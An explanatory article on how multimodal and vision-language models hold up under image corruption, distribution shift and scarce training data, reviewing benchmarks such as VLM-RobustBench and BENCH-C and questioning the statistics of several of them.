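# Robustness of multimodal learning to noisy inputs, out-of-distribution data and small training samples

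## What does robustness mean for a model that combines several inputs?

Multimodal learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with models that take several kinds of input at once. These kinds of input, called modalities, include images, text, sound, and readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. The most common pairing is an image with text, and models that take both are called vision-language models. People use them to search photo collections, ask questions about documents and medical scans, and interpret what a vehicle's cameras record.

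Robustness is, roughly, a model's ability to keep performing when conditions change. Developers normally judge a model by its accuracy on a test set, which is a set of examples held back from the same collection as the training data, so a good score may not carry over to new conditions. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) describes a model that graded diabetic eye disease as well as certified ophthalmologists during development, but could not grade many of the photographs in a field study in Thailand because of poor lighting. A second modality can help because it may contain information that the first has lost, but it can also introduce faults of its own.

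A model might receive a photograph of a road sign, taken from a car, and the question "What must the driver do here?" In many countries a red octagon means stop and an inverted triangle with a red border means give way, but Japan's stop sign is an inverted red triangle. How a model handles such a photograph, and where it goes wrong, depends a good deal on its design.

### CLIP-type models

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP has two networks, an image encoder that turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers) and a text encoder that turns text into a vector of the same length. Training adjusts both encoders until a picture and its caption get similar vectors.

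The training runs in batches of N pairs, with N = 32,768 for CLIP. Write $u_i$ for the vector of the i-th image and $v_j$ for the vector of the j-th text, both scaled to length 1, so that the product $u_i \cdot v_j$ is the cosine of the angle between them. It equals 1 when the two point the same way. Training then lowers this quantity, the contrastive loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{u_i\cdot v_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{u_j\cdot v_i/\tau}}\right]$$

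The left-hand fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the correct caption for image i, out of all the captions in the batch. The right-hand fraction is the probability of the correct image for caption i, out of all the images. The temperature τ, which the model also learns, controls how sharply the probabilities favour the closest match. The loss falls as the N true pairs move together and the N² − N false pairs move apart. Every pairing in the data counts as correct, even if the caption doesn't describe the image.

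Once trained, such a model can classify images "zero-shot", meaning without any labelled examples of the task. The user writes one text for each class, such as "A photo of a stop sign" and "A photo of a give-way sign". The text encoder turns these into vectors, the image encoder does the same for the photograph, and the model picks the class whose text vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image's. On ImageNet, a standard collection of object photographs in 1,000 classes, CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy this way without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training images. The model doesn't receive the driver's question, so someone has to turn it into a list of possible answers beforehand, and the model cannot choose a sign that isn't on the list.

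Radford and colleagues list recognising German traffic signs among the tasks on which zero-shot CLIP was weak. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) later introduced TS-1M, a collection of over a million sign images from around the world in 454 categories. Given only the category names, zero-shot CLIP classified 6.6% of the test images correctly, compared with about 0.2% for random guessing. After fine-tuning, meaning further training on the labelled signs, it classified about 95% correctly. A likely reason for the gap is that few captions on the web name a road sign by its official category.

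### Fusion models

A fusion model merges features from several modalities to make one prediction, usually a choice from a fixed list of answers. In the road sign example, the inputs are the photograph and the question.

Early fusion merges the inputs before most of the processing. The model concatenates the image features and the question features and passes the combined vector through one network. That network can learn how the inputs relate, for instance that a question about colour and a question about the driver's duty require different details of the same picture. But bad features from one input also pass through every later layer.

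In late fusion each modality has its own network and its own prediction, and the model combines only the predictions, for instance as a weighted average:

$$p = w\,p_{\text{image}} + (1-w)\,p_{\text{question}}$$

These terms are used loosely, and many designs merge their inputs somewhere between early and late. Late fusion keeps a fault in one input from affecting the other branch, but neither branch can use the other's information. Suppose a model answers questions about road signs in images. The question alone does not determine the answer, so the question branch can only reflect how often each answer went with that question in training. It gives "stop" 0.3 and "give way" 0.7 because give-way signs were more frequent. On a clear day the image branch gives "stop" 0.9, and with equal weights the average is 0.6 for "stop", the right answer. In fog the image branch gives each answer 0.5, so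 "give way" wins with 0.6 because of the question branch, which has no information about this particular sign.

A model that gives each modality a fixed weight cannot adjust when its quality changes. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2024) point out in their survey, *Multimodal Fusion on Low-quality Data*, that the quality of a modality often varies from one sample to the next. For example, an ordinary camera is less informative than a thermal one in low light.

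### Multimodal language models

A multimodal language model answers in free text. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, a textbook on vision-language models, divides the design into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that connects them. The encoder typically cuts the image into small patches, for example 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a vector, or visual token. In LLaVA, a well-known open model, the connecting part is a projector, a small network that converts the visual tokens into the kind of vector the language model uses for words. The language model then receives the visual tokens v along with the question q, and produces an answer y one token at a time:

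$$p(y \mid v, q) = \prod_{i} p(y_i \mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1},\, v,\, q)$$

Developers can train the encoder, projector and language model separately. For example, Zhao and colleagues trained only the projector when they adapted LLaVA to road signs.

A language model doesn't need a list of possible answers, so it can produce a sentence such as "The driver must stop and let other traffic pass". But it can also produce a fluent, plausible answer when the visual tokens contain almost no information. Researchers can check for this by removing the image and measuring how much accuracy falls. This drop is the visual gain, which some researchers call multi-modal gain.

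### Noise

Fog is a corruption, a degradation of the input that nobody designed to fool the model. In a CLIP-type model, it moves the image vector while the text vectors stay where they are. The image vector for the foggy octagon may end up closer to "give-way sign" than to "stop sign", and the model will still pick a class because the probabilities over the listed classes always add up to one. In an early-fusion model, the weakened image features mix with the question features from the start. In a multimodal language model, fog first degrades the visual tokens for the patches that show the sign's outline and lettering, and the language model replaces the missing detail with whatever usually follows such a question.

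*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, whose design later corruption tests have followed. It applies 15 types of corruption, such as fog, to ImageNet's validation images at five levels of severity. These corruptions don't depend on the model being tested, so the tests average its accuracy across them. An adversarial perturbation, by contrast, is a small change that an attacker computes to make a particular model fail.

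Zhang and colleagues distinguish noise within one modality, such as sensor error, from cross-modal noise, where each input is fine by itself but the inputs do not match. They note that the text in social media posts is often unrelated to the picture. A missing modality is the extreme case of a low-quality input, as when a camera fails or a patient declines one of the scans that a diagnostic model expects.

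The effect of noise depends greatly on whether it is in the test input or the training data. Fog on the windscreen spoils the model's answer for that photograph but doesn't change the model. If a training set pairs thousands of photographs of stop signs with captions like "our holiday in Osaka", the contrastive loss moves the representations of those images and captions closer together. The error stays in the model's weights, so it affects clear photographs too.

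### Distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is tested or used on. Test data from a different distribution than the training data are out-of-distribution. Fog in test photographs is a shift in this broad sense if the training photographs contain none, but "distribution shift" usually refers to changes in what the photographs show and how often.

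*A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021) offers a useful way to sort these changes. It describes each image by a label, here the meaning of the sign, and by other attributes, such as the country. The joint distribution of the label and one attribute splits into two factors:

$$p(\text{label}, \text{attribute}) = p(\text{attribute})\; p(\text{label} \mid \text{attribute})$$

A change in either factor is a shift. When the attribute takes a value that never occurred in training, the signs can look different, as with a first photograph from Japan. When a value was rare in training but is common in use, the frequencies have changed. The other factor, the link between attribute and label, can also change. In an example from *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025), every square in the training data is red, every ellipse yellow and every heart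 blue. Such a link is called a spurious correlation. A classifier can use it to identify every shape in the training data, but it fails as soon as the colours vary.

The Japanese stop sign poses two of these problems, because it looks new and breaks the link between inverted triangles and giving way. A CLIP-type model may well place the photograph nearest to "give-way sign". A fusion model with a fixed answer list has the same weakness, and weighting its branches by confidence doesn't help if the image branch is confident about the wrong answer. The multimodal language model has one advantage, because its training text may include the fact that Japan's stop sign is a triangle. It can use that fact if the visual tokens preserve the shape and the lettering.

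The text can also shift while the images stay the same. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on road signs with category names as the texts, and it classified 95.5% of the test images correctly. When they added accurate descriptions of the typical scene and the traffic rule to each name at test time, the fine-tuned model's accuracy fell to 67.4%, although the same descriptions had raised zero-shot CLIP's accuracy from 6.6% to 9.7%. Robustness tests that vary only the images would miss this drop.

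### Scarcity

Suppose someone now collects ten labelled photographs of the Japanese sign and trains the model on them. Adapting a model with so few examples is called few-shot learning. The number of labelled examples per class is written K, which is usually between 1 and 16 in few-shot learning and is 10 in this case.

Learning from a small sample is difficult partly because the examples are ambiguous. Radford and colleagues observe that a single image contains many visual concepts, and that many hypotheses fit a handful of examples. If all ten photographs show the same sunny street, a blue sky predicts "stop" as well as a red triangle does. A small sample thus produces spurious correlations by chance, and one wrong label among ten makes a tenth of the evidence wrong.

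A CLIP-type model can use a text description of the sign in place of some of the missing pictures. Fine-tuning it is risky, because the version that Zhao and colleagues used has about 150 million parameters and ten photographs constrain very few of them. A fusion model trained from scratch is at a greater disadvantage, because it must learn both what the sign looks like and how much to rely on each input from the same ten photographs. The LLaVA version in Zhao and colleagues' study has about 7 billion parameters. Training only the projector leaves most of them unchanged, but the encoder then cannot learn to pick up details that it does not already detect.

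### Robust to what?

Freiesleben and Grote argue that calling a model robust means little without specifying what it is robust to. In their account, robustness relates a target, such as accuracy, to a modifier, such as the data the model receives in use. One must also state how far the modifier may change and how much loss in the target is tolerable. The tolerable loss is much smaller for a medical decision aid than for a spam filter.

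The results of Zhao and colleagues show why this precision matters. Each model below was fine-tuned on road signs, and ResNet-50 takes only images as input.

| Test images | CLIP | LLaVA | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full test set | 95.3% | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Datasets and regions left out of fine-tuning | 93.5% | 90.4% | 89.0% |
| Signs smaller than 30 × 30 pixels | 93.1% | 89.3% | 87.7% |
| Categories with fewer than 40 test images | 92.9% | 86.6% | 83.8% |

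ResNet-50 loses under 4 points on new regions and datasets but almost 9 on rare categories, so a single figure for its robustness would be uninformative. Even "new regions" is too coarse a category, because which model does better depends on the region left out of fine-tuning. With Polish signs left out, LLaVA scored 95.7% on them and ResNet-50 84.6%. ResNet-50 did better when German signs were left out, scoring 94.9% to LLaVA's 90.1%.

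The drops in these rows do not isolate a single cause, because the rows contain different images and the second averages over ten separate training runs. The rare categories are also not very rare, since 40 test images correspond to nearly 180 training images at the collection's overall ratio. CLIP's web data may well have included Polish road signs, even though the fine-tuning left them out. CLIP was also already ahead on the full test set. Because of such head starts, some researchers look instead at effective robustness, the accuracy under shift beyond what accuracy on the original test set predicts.

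Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, proves that it is too strict to require a model to keep its answer under every sufficiently small change to every realistic input, instead of only under named changes. Suppose a picture of a stop sign can be turned into a picture of a give-way sign in tiny steps, with a realistic image at each step. If the model must keep the answer "stop" under any change smaller than some fixed size, it must keep it after the first step, then after the next, and so on until the picture shows a give-way sign. Only a model that answers "stop" to every picture, or to none, can meet this requirement. Letting the permitted size vary from input to input avoids the problem, but Hornischer considers the resulting guarantee too weak and sees more promise in a probabilistic version without a sharp cut-off. Tests like ImageNet-C measure something more modest,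 a model's average performance over changes that the test designers have listed.

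## How much do blurred, noisy or distorted images hurt vision-language models?

Most everyday image corruptions reduce the accuracy of multimodal language models only slightly, but a few reduce it by 25 points or more. The broadest evidence comes from *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026), which applies the approach of ImageNet-C, a test for image classifiers, to models that answer questions about images. It covers 49 image changes in 133 settings. Forty-two of the changes, such as fog, blur and JPEG compression, have three severity levels (low, medium and high), and the other seven, such as turning the image upside down, have only one.

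*VLM-RobustBench* exists in two versions. The first tests 11 open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. The later version, for the machine learning conference ICML, tests 15 models, including OpenAI's proprietary GPT-5.4-mini. Both report an average loss of about 8 points from mild glass blur and a largest loss of about 34 points. The more detailed figures below come from the first version and, except where the text mentions reasoning, from the nine models that answered directly.

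Each model answered multiple-choice questions from two collections. The 869 questions sampled from MMBench are mostly about what an image shows. The 532 sampled from MMMU-Pro are professional-level questions with ten options each, and many of them depend more on knowledge and reasoning. Only the images changed between tests, while the questions and answer options stayed the same.

### Small average losses and a few large ones

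On MMBench, the models answered 85% to 91% of the questions correctly with clean images. Corrupting the images lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points at low severity, 1.9 at medium and 4.6 at high. The drops varied widely. At low severity, accuracy fell by at most one point in 304 of the 378 combinations of model and corruption, and by more than ten points in only two. At high severity, it fell by more than ten points in 38 combinations.

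Upsampling, which enlarges the image and fills in the new pixels by interpolation, lowered every model's MMBench score the most. At its strongest, it lowered scores by between 26.3 points (Qwen3-VL-4B) and 33.9 points (Molmo2-8B). Elastic distortion, which warps the image as if it were printed on rubber, caused the second-largest drop for every model, between 23 and 29 points. The table shows the average drop in MMBench points for two of the model families. Zoom blur smears the image outwards from its centre, and shot noise looks like the grain in a low-light photograph.

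| Corruption | Qwen3-VL: low | medium | high | InternVL3.5: low | medium | high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upsampling | 2.3 | 13.1 | 28.7 | 3.8 | 17.6 | 30.6 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.8 | 6.0 | 25.3 | 0.8 | 7.9 | 26.3 |
| Zoom blur | 0.6 | 4.7 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 7.2 | 13.4 |
| Shot noise | 0.6 | 2.2 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 12.4 |
| Glass blur | 7.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 | 9.8 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

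Strong shot noise hurt InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 more than twice as much as it hurt Qwen3-VL or Molmo2. Model size made less difference than model family. The smallest and largest Qwen3-VL models each lost more than a tenth of their MMBench accuracy in 3.8% of settings.

The upsampling result is odd, because enlarging a picture does not by itself remove information. Saxena and colleagues give the scale factors (1.5, 3 and 6) but do not describe what happens to the image afterwards. If it is cropped or shrunk before it reaches the encoder, that step may cause much of the harm. The 34-point figure is therefore hard to apply to any particular camera or app, but it suggests that developers should check how their own software resizes images.

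Saxena and colleagues call the models "semantically strong but spatially fragile". They hypothesize that, because the visual encoder reads the image in small patches, warping or resampling produces patches unlike those it learned from, while darkening or compression leaves the layout within each patch mostly intact. They did not test this, and their results only partly fit it. Rotation by 30 degrees, shearing and changes of perspective are also spatial changes, but none is among the five most harmful corruptions for any model on MMBench. The damage seems to come more from changes to fine local structure than from changes to geometry in general.

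Studies of CLIP-type models, whose encoders many multimodal language models reuse, report broadly similar results. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) summarises two of them. Bao and colleagues found that corruption shrinks the differences between image vectors, both within and between classes, so the vectors for pictures of different things end up closer together. Tu and colleagues compared 84 CLIP models and found that sensitivity to blur depends strongly on the encoder's design.

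Some of the on-off changes also lowered scores considerably. MMBench scores fell by 10.3 points when the image was turned upside down, 10.1 when its colours were inverted and 6.9 when it was mirrored, but only 3.2 when colour was removed. The losses from flipping the image or inverting its colours are partly an artefact of the scoring, because the answer key stayed the same. In a mirrored photograph, a cup that was to the left of the plate is now on its right, and in a colour-inverted one, a white car is black. A model that describes such an image accurately is marked wrong, and the study does not separate these cases from genuine failures.

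### Does a worse-looking image do more harm?

Saxena and colleagues conclude that how degraded an image looks is a weak predictor of how much a model's performance drops. Their main example is glass blur, which scrambles nearby pixels as if the image were seen through textured glass. At low severity, it lowered MMBench scores by 8.1 points, whereas the heaviest JPEG compression lowered scores for the Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 families by less than one point.

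This comparison shows that the type of corruption matters a lot. It shows less about severity, because "low" glass blur and "low" compression may not be equally mild. Following a single corruption as it gets stronger is a fairer test of severity. On MMBench, the rank correlation between severity and loss averaged 0.71, where 1 would mean that every step up in severity increased the loss. Worse images therefore usually did more harm on that benchmark. On MMMU-Pro, the correlation was only 0.34, and the losses were out of order in 56% of the low-to-high sequences, compared with 30% on MMBench.

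Much of that disorder may be sampling error. For a model that answers 35% of 532 questions correctly, the standard error of the score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.35 \times 0.65}{532}} \approx 0.021,$$

or about 2 points. A comparison on the same questions is more precise, because only the answers that change can affect it. At low severity about 4% of the MMMU-Pro answers changed, which gives a standard error of nearly 1 point for the loss. But the average loss there was only 0.4 points at low severity and 0.9 at medium. With differences this small, chance will often put the three levels in the wrong order. Pure chance would do so five times out of six.

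The MMMU-Pro sample may also be smaller than the 532 questions the paper states. Every clean accuracy the paper reports for MMMU-Pro corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 324, and some, such as 33.0%, are impossible with 532. With 324 questions, the standard error of a score would rise to about 2.6 points. Small losses on MMMU-Pro could be due to chance with either sample size.

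Glass blur is an exception, since in both families in the table it did less harm as its labelled strength increased. The settings may explain this. The only glass-blur parameter the paper lists is the width of the blur, which grows from 0.5 to 1.3. If the scrambling of pixels stays the same while the blur widens, the blur will smooth over some of the scrambling, and the images labelled "high" may be easier to read.

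### Visual gain and relative corruption error

A loss of ten points means one thing on questions that nobody could answer without the picture and another on questions that a well-read model can often guess. Saxena and colleagues therefore also ran every model with the image removed, to measure its visual gain (VG), the accuracy that the image adds. The gain averaged 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. Dividing the loss from a corruption by the visual gain gives the relative corruption error, the share of the image's benefit that the corruption removes:

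$$\text{RCE} = \frac{\text{accuracy with the clean image} - \text{accuracy with the corrupted image}}{\text{VG}} \times 100\%$$

Qwen3-VL-4B lost at most 26.3 points on MMBench and had a visual gain of 48.2, so its worst relative corruption error was 26.3 / 48.2 ≈ 55%. Gemma-3-12B lost fewer points, at most 9.9 on MMMU-Pro, but its visual gain there was only 10.8, so its relative error was higher, at 9.9 / 10.8 ≈ 92%. In that setting, Gemma did hardly better with the upsampled image than with no image.

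Other measures would not show this. *BRUCE* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026), a robustness test on chemistry and mathematics questions, instead divides the loss by the clean accuracy. Gemma's 9.9-point loss would then be 30% of its 33.0% clean accuracy, which includes answers the model gets right without the image. The test's overall index averages this figure with up to three others, which measure how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy, how varied its answers are, and how often correct answers turn into wrong ones. Rehman and Shafique report that high accuracy on clean images did not reliably predict robustness as the blur, rotation, cropping or loss of contrast increased.

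Relative corruption error also has a weakness, because it is unstable when the visual gain is small. Qwen3-VL-4B gained 7.1 points from the images in MMMU-Pro. Strong elastic distortion lowered its score by 7.4 points, a relative error of 104%, which would mean that the distorted image was worse than none. Averaged over all 133 settings, the same model's relative error was −6.8%. Saxena and colleagues take this to mean that corruption improved the model's performance and that the model relies very little on the image. But 6.8% of 7.1 points is only half a point, well within the sampling error. Their second conclusion is better supported, at least on MMMU-Pro.

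Models that use the image more can also lose more accuracy when it is degraded. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 35.2% on MMMU-Pro when answering directly, and lost at most 9.0 points with degraded images. The "Thinking" version of the same size, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, scored 50.0% and lost up to 23.1 points. The longer reasoning improved the model's overall performance but did not compensate for degraded images.

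### Newer and larger models

The first version of *VLM-RobustBench* tests fairly small models. Results for larger models are scattered across studies that mainly address other subjects, and no published corruption test appears to cover the strongest models of autumn 2026.

The most careful of these results comes from *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), which gave images to GLM-5.3, a recent open-weight language model, through a trained projector and left the language model itself unchanged. On 1,730 MMMU-Pro questions, it scored 62.9% with the images and 41.9% without them, a visual gain of 21.0 points (uncertainty interval 18.5 to 23.6). Gaussian noise, which adds a random value to each pixel, did no clear harm up to a strength of σ = 0.10. Accuracy was 0.4 to 1.9 points higher with noise than with clean images, but the intervals for these differences all included zero.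 The strongest Gaussian noise in *VLM-RobustBench* has the same nominal strength.

Much stronger noise did lower accuracy. On a smaller set of 180 questions, GLM-5.3 lost 5.6 points at σ = 0.25, 9.4 at σ = 0.5 and 19.4 at σ = 1.0. At σ = 1.0 it answered 41.7% correctly, almost the same as its score without images on the full set, so the noise had probably removed nearly all the benefit of the images. With only 180 questions, the interval around the 19.4-point loss runs from 12.8 to 26.1.

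*Towards Generalizable Visually Grounded Exploration of Household Devices* (2026) tests models that operate household devices from images. Google's Gemini-3-Flash succeeded in 55.0% of the tasks with clean images, 51.1% under heavy compression and 38.5% under strong Gaussian blur. Most of the loss from blur occurred between a blur width of 1 (51.9% success) and a width of 3 (40.9%). Compression was the milder problem, as in *VLM-RobustBench*.

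The same blur can do more harm in one part of a scientific figure than in another, depending on whether the hidden detail can be inferred from the rest of the figure. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) blurred both recoverable and unrecoverable parts of charts and used GPT-4o to score the models' answers. For the best models, blurring recoverable parts lowered the score by 1 to 3 points, while blurring unrecoverable parts lowered it by about 8 to 10. GPT-5.2, for instance, fell from 91.6 to 88.9 when the blurred parts were recoverable and to 81.7 when they were not. A capable model can apparently fill in a missing detail when the context determines it, but otherwise it can only guess or say that it cannot tell.

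### The visual-quality paradox

In some tests, models score higher with damaged images than with clean ones. Xing, Guo and colleagues (2025) named this effect in *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They applied Gaussian noise, motion blur, defocus blur, snow and fog to the images of several benchmarks. The contrast is clearest in MathVista, which contains mathematical questions about figures, and TextVQA, which contains questions about text in photographs. The scores are accuracy in per cent.

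| Benchmark and model | Clean | Noise | Motion blur | Defocus blur | Snow | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 23.3 | 24.2 | 24.4 | 24.4 | 24.1 | 24.8 |
| MathVista, LLaVA-1.6-7B | 26.5 | 29.8 | 25.2 | 25.7 | 28.7 | 30.7 |
| MathVista, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 61.6 | 57.5 | 56.6 | 56.5 | 52.9 | 61.6 |
| TextVQA, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 58.2 | 56.5 | 54.3 | 54.1 | 53.2 | 57.1 |
| TextVQA, LLaVA-1.6-7B | 63.8 | 59.1 | 55.1 | 51.5 | 55.4 | 62.7 |
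| TextVQA, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 77.9 | 65.5 | 61.4 | 54.2 | 64.6 | 73.7 |

Every corruption lowered the scores on TextVQA, in the worst case by almost 24 points. Letters are small, and blur removes the fine detail that distinguishes them. On MathVista, however, LLaVA-1.5 did slightly better with every kind of corruption, by 1.08 points on average. Xing and colleagues suggest that corruption can suppress irrelevant detail and lead the model to focus on the relevant parts of the image. To support this, they measured how widely LLaVA-1.5 spreads its attention over an image when it answers questions from ScienceQA, a collection of school science problems. Its attention was generally more concentrated when the images were corrupted, and became more so as the corruption increased.

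These scores are reported without uncertainties, and the gains could be due to chance. The MathVista scores appear to come from a set of 1,000 questions, which would give an accuracy of 23.3% a standard error of about 1.3 points, more than the average gain of 1.08. LLaVA-1.5 improved under all five corruptions, but these gains are not independent evidence because all five comparisons use the same questions and the same clean score. If the clean score happened to be a little low, all five would show a gain. On the image questions of ScienceQA, LLaVA-1.6 gained 0.35 points on average, which is about seven more correct answers if the set has 2,017 questions, as the scores suggest.

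The largest gain, LLaVA-1.6's rise from 26.5% to 30.7% on MathVista with fog, is harder to dismiss. It is about two standard errors if the two scores are treated as independent, and the real uncertainty is probably smaller because both runs used the same questions. But it is also the largest of the table's fifteen MathVista differences, and the largest of that many will often look significant by chance.

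The gains also occur mainly in weak models. Qwen2.5-VL, which answers more than twice as many MathVista questions correctly, lost 4 to 9 points under every corruption except fog, which left its score unchanged. Microsoft's Phi-3-Vision fell from 45.2% to about 32.5% under both kinds of blur. Its results with fog are identical to those with clean images in all thirteen columns of the MathVista table, which suggests that the fog was never applied. A model that gets little information from clean figures loses little when they are degraded, and small random changes can then push its score either way. The attention measurements are also inconclusive, since a model can concentrate on the wrong part of an image. The evidence for the paradox is therefore weak, while the harm to reading text is large and consistent.

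### Restoring the image first

Xing and colleagues tried repairing damaged images with several existing restoration models before giving them to vision-language models, and the results were mixed at best. Motion blur reduced Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on TextVQA from 77.9% to 61.4%. Restoring the blurred images with NAFNet, a network trained to remove blur and noise, raised accuracy to 70.3%, but restoring them with SUPIR, a generative model, lowered it to 38.3%. This is likely because a generative model fills in plausible detail, which can include letters that were not in the original image. On MathVista, restoration with NAFNet lowered Qwen's accuracy further for both noisy and blurred images.

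Some of the other restoration results look like errors in the pipeline. Qwen2.5-VL scored 0.00% on the image questions of ScienceQA after every kind of restoration, although random guessing on multiple-choice questions would do better. LLaVA-1.5 scored the same 31.0% on another benchmark, MMMU, for all five corruptions after restoration with NAFNet or its counterpart for weather. The TextVQA scores vary more believably, so they are better evidence that restoration can fail.

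*Res-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the same 1,200 questions with the image at twelve sizes, from 112 to 1,344 pixels on the longer side. It excluded questions that two strong models could both answer without the picture. Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, answered 42.0% correctly at the smallest size and 58.4% at 560 pixels, and hardly improved at larger sizes. Super-resolution, which estimates the missing detail of a small image, raised accuracy on the shrunken pictures. It helped more than padding them with white space, which makes the image larger but adds no information.

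Model design also affected how much accuracy fell on small images. Models that process an image at its own resolution, such as Qwen2.5-VL, were generally more accurate on large images but lost more accuracy on small ones. Qwen2.5-VL fell from 59.9% at the largest size to 36.2% at the smallest, while LLaVA-OneVision, which cuts large images into tiles, fell from 53.8% to 42.0%. A developer who expects mostly small or low-quality images might therefore prefer LLaVA-OneVision, despite its lower peak score.

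Xing and colleagues conclude from their own results that restoration aims at what looks good to people, and that a model may need something else. Their alternative, visual-quality test-time tuning (VQ-TTT), adjusts the image for the model. It first blurs a copy of the image v with a Gaussian kernel K of width σ, and then combines the original with the copy:

$$v' = (1+b)\,v - b\,(v * K_\sigma)$$

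The method learns both b and σ. Setting b = 0 leaves the image unchanged, and b = −1 replaces it with its blurred copy. Setting b = 1 gives v + (v − v∗K), which sharpens edges and fine detail by adding the difference between the original and its blurred copy back to the original. The method also trains small additional matrices, with about 100,000 parameters in total, in the first two layers of the image encoder, and keeps all the original weights fixed.

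There are no correct answers to learn from during use, so VQ-TTT minimises the entropy of the model's predictions:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{y} p(y \mid v', t)\,\log p(y \mid v', t)$$

Here t is the question and y ranges over the possible outputs. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many answers and low when it favours one, so the training selects the version of the image that makes the model most certain.

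The reported improvements are small. LLaVA-1.5 rose from 23.3% to 24.4% on MathVista and from 58.2% to 58.7% on TextVQA, and its largest gain was 2.7 points, on MMMU. LLaVA-1.6 gained at most 1.0 point. The baseline scores on these benchmarks are the same as those for clean images in the earlier experiments, so the comparison appears to show VQ-TTT's effect on undamaged images, not how much it helps with fog or blur. The objective is also risky because it can make a model more certain of a wrong answer.

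### When the answer stays the same

Accuracy measures only whether the model's first choice is right. Sui, Li and colleagues also examined how the model divides its probability among the options in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025). They built a test for this purpose, BENCH-C, because many benchmark questions get the same answer however bad the image is, so they are of little use for measuring robustness.

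They began with 4,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks and gave them to three small models, with 19 types of corruption at five levels of severity. For each question they measured how much the answer changed as the severity increased. If a question has K options, and option k makes up a fraction π_k of the five answers, the score is

$$G = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1 - \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k^2\right)$$

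A model that answers A at all five levels gets G = 0. If it answers A three times and B twice on a question with four options, G = 4/3 × (1 − 0.36 − 0.16) = 0.64. Only 1,750 questions got a score above zero from all three models. From these, Sui and colleagues kept the 849 that scored highest on a combination of changeable answers and unusual content. They then tested 13 models on 80,655 corrupted versions of these questions, covering 19 corruptions at five levels each.

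Two quantities describe what happens to the probabilities. One is the entropy, scaled to run from 0 (all probability on one option) to 1 (an even spread). The other is the gap between confidence and correctness:

$$C = \left|\,\text{correct} - \max_k p_k\,\right|$$

Here "correct" is 1 if the model's first choice is right and 0 otherwise, and max p is the probability of that choice. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.85 with the clean image and the other three options 0.05 each. With a blurred image, it gives the right answer 0.40 and the others 0.35, 0.15 and 0.10. The answer is still correct, so accuracy has not changed, but the gap has grown from 0.15 to 0.60 and the entropy from 0.42 to 0.90. A little more blur might well change the answer. The gap also grows when a model becomes more confident in a wrong answer, for instance when that answer's probability rises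 from 0.30 to 0.90.

Mild corruption could raise accuracy while these distributions got worse. Some correct answers survived with less support, some wrong answers became more confident, and some wrong answers became right without strong support. The higher scores in the visual-quality paradox may therefore come at least partly from unstable answers that happen to change from wrong to right. The first version of *VLM-RobustBench* reports a similar pattern. At low severity on MMMU-Pro, 2.2% of answers went from right to wrong and 1.7% from wrong to right, so most changes cancelled out and the net loss was only about 0.4 points.

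BENCH-C is a diagnostic test, and its accuracy figures are a poor guide to ordinary use. Its questions were chosen because their answers change easily, so they will show more changes in both directions than typical questions would. The selection does not depend heavily on any one of the three small models, since at least 641 of the 849 questions remained when Sui and colleagues repeated it with one model left out. They also caution that the option probabilities are not calibrated, so a model that assigns a probability of 0.8 may not be right 80% of the time. They use these probabilities only to compare the same model's results on the clean and damaged versions of an image.

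## Do the models use the image, or answer from the text?

A model that answers from the question alone loses no accuracy when the image gets worse, so it would appear perfectly robust in a corruption test. This may explain some of the small losses from blur and noise. Researchers can check by measuring the visual gain, or by replacing the image and seeing whether the answer changes. They have mostly used both methods on medical questions, where the text often includes a patient's history.

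### Medical questions without their images

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, a Microsoft Research study, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave six models multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, 743 from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and 1,141 from *JAMA*. Each question pairs a short case description with one or more images, such as an X-ray or a photograph of a rash. The models answered every question with and without its images. The researchers also selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians said require the image. Many of these ask little more than what the diagnosis is. Random guessing would get 20% of the 175 right. The table gives accuracy in per cent for five of the models.

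| Model | NEJM: with images | without | JAMA: with images | without | 175 questions: with images | without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 86.6 | 82.9 | 66.3 | 37.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 | 65.0 | 84.8 | 74.9 | 67.4 | 37.1 |
| o3 | 80.9 | 67.0 | 84.8 | 82.7 | 61.7 | 37.7 |
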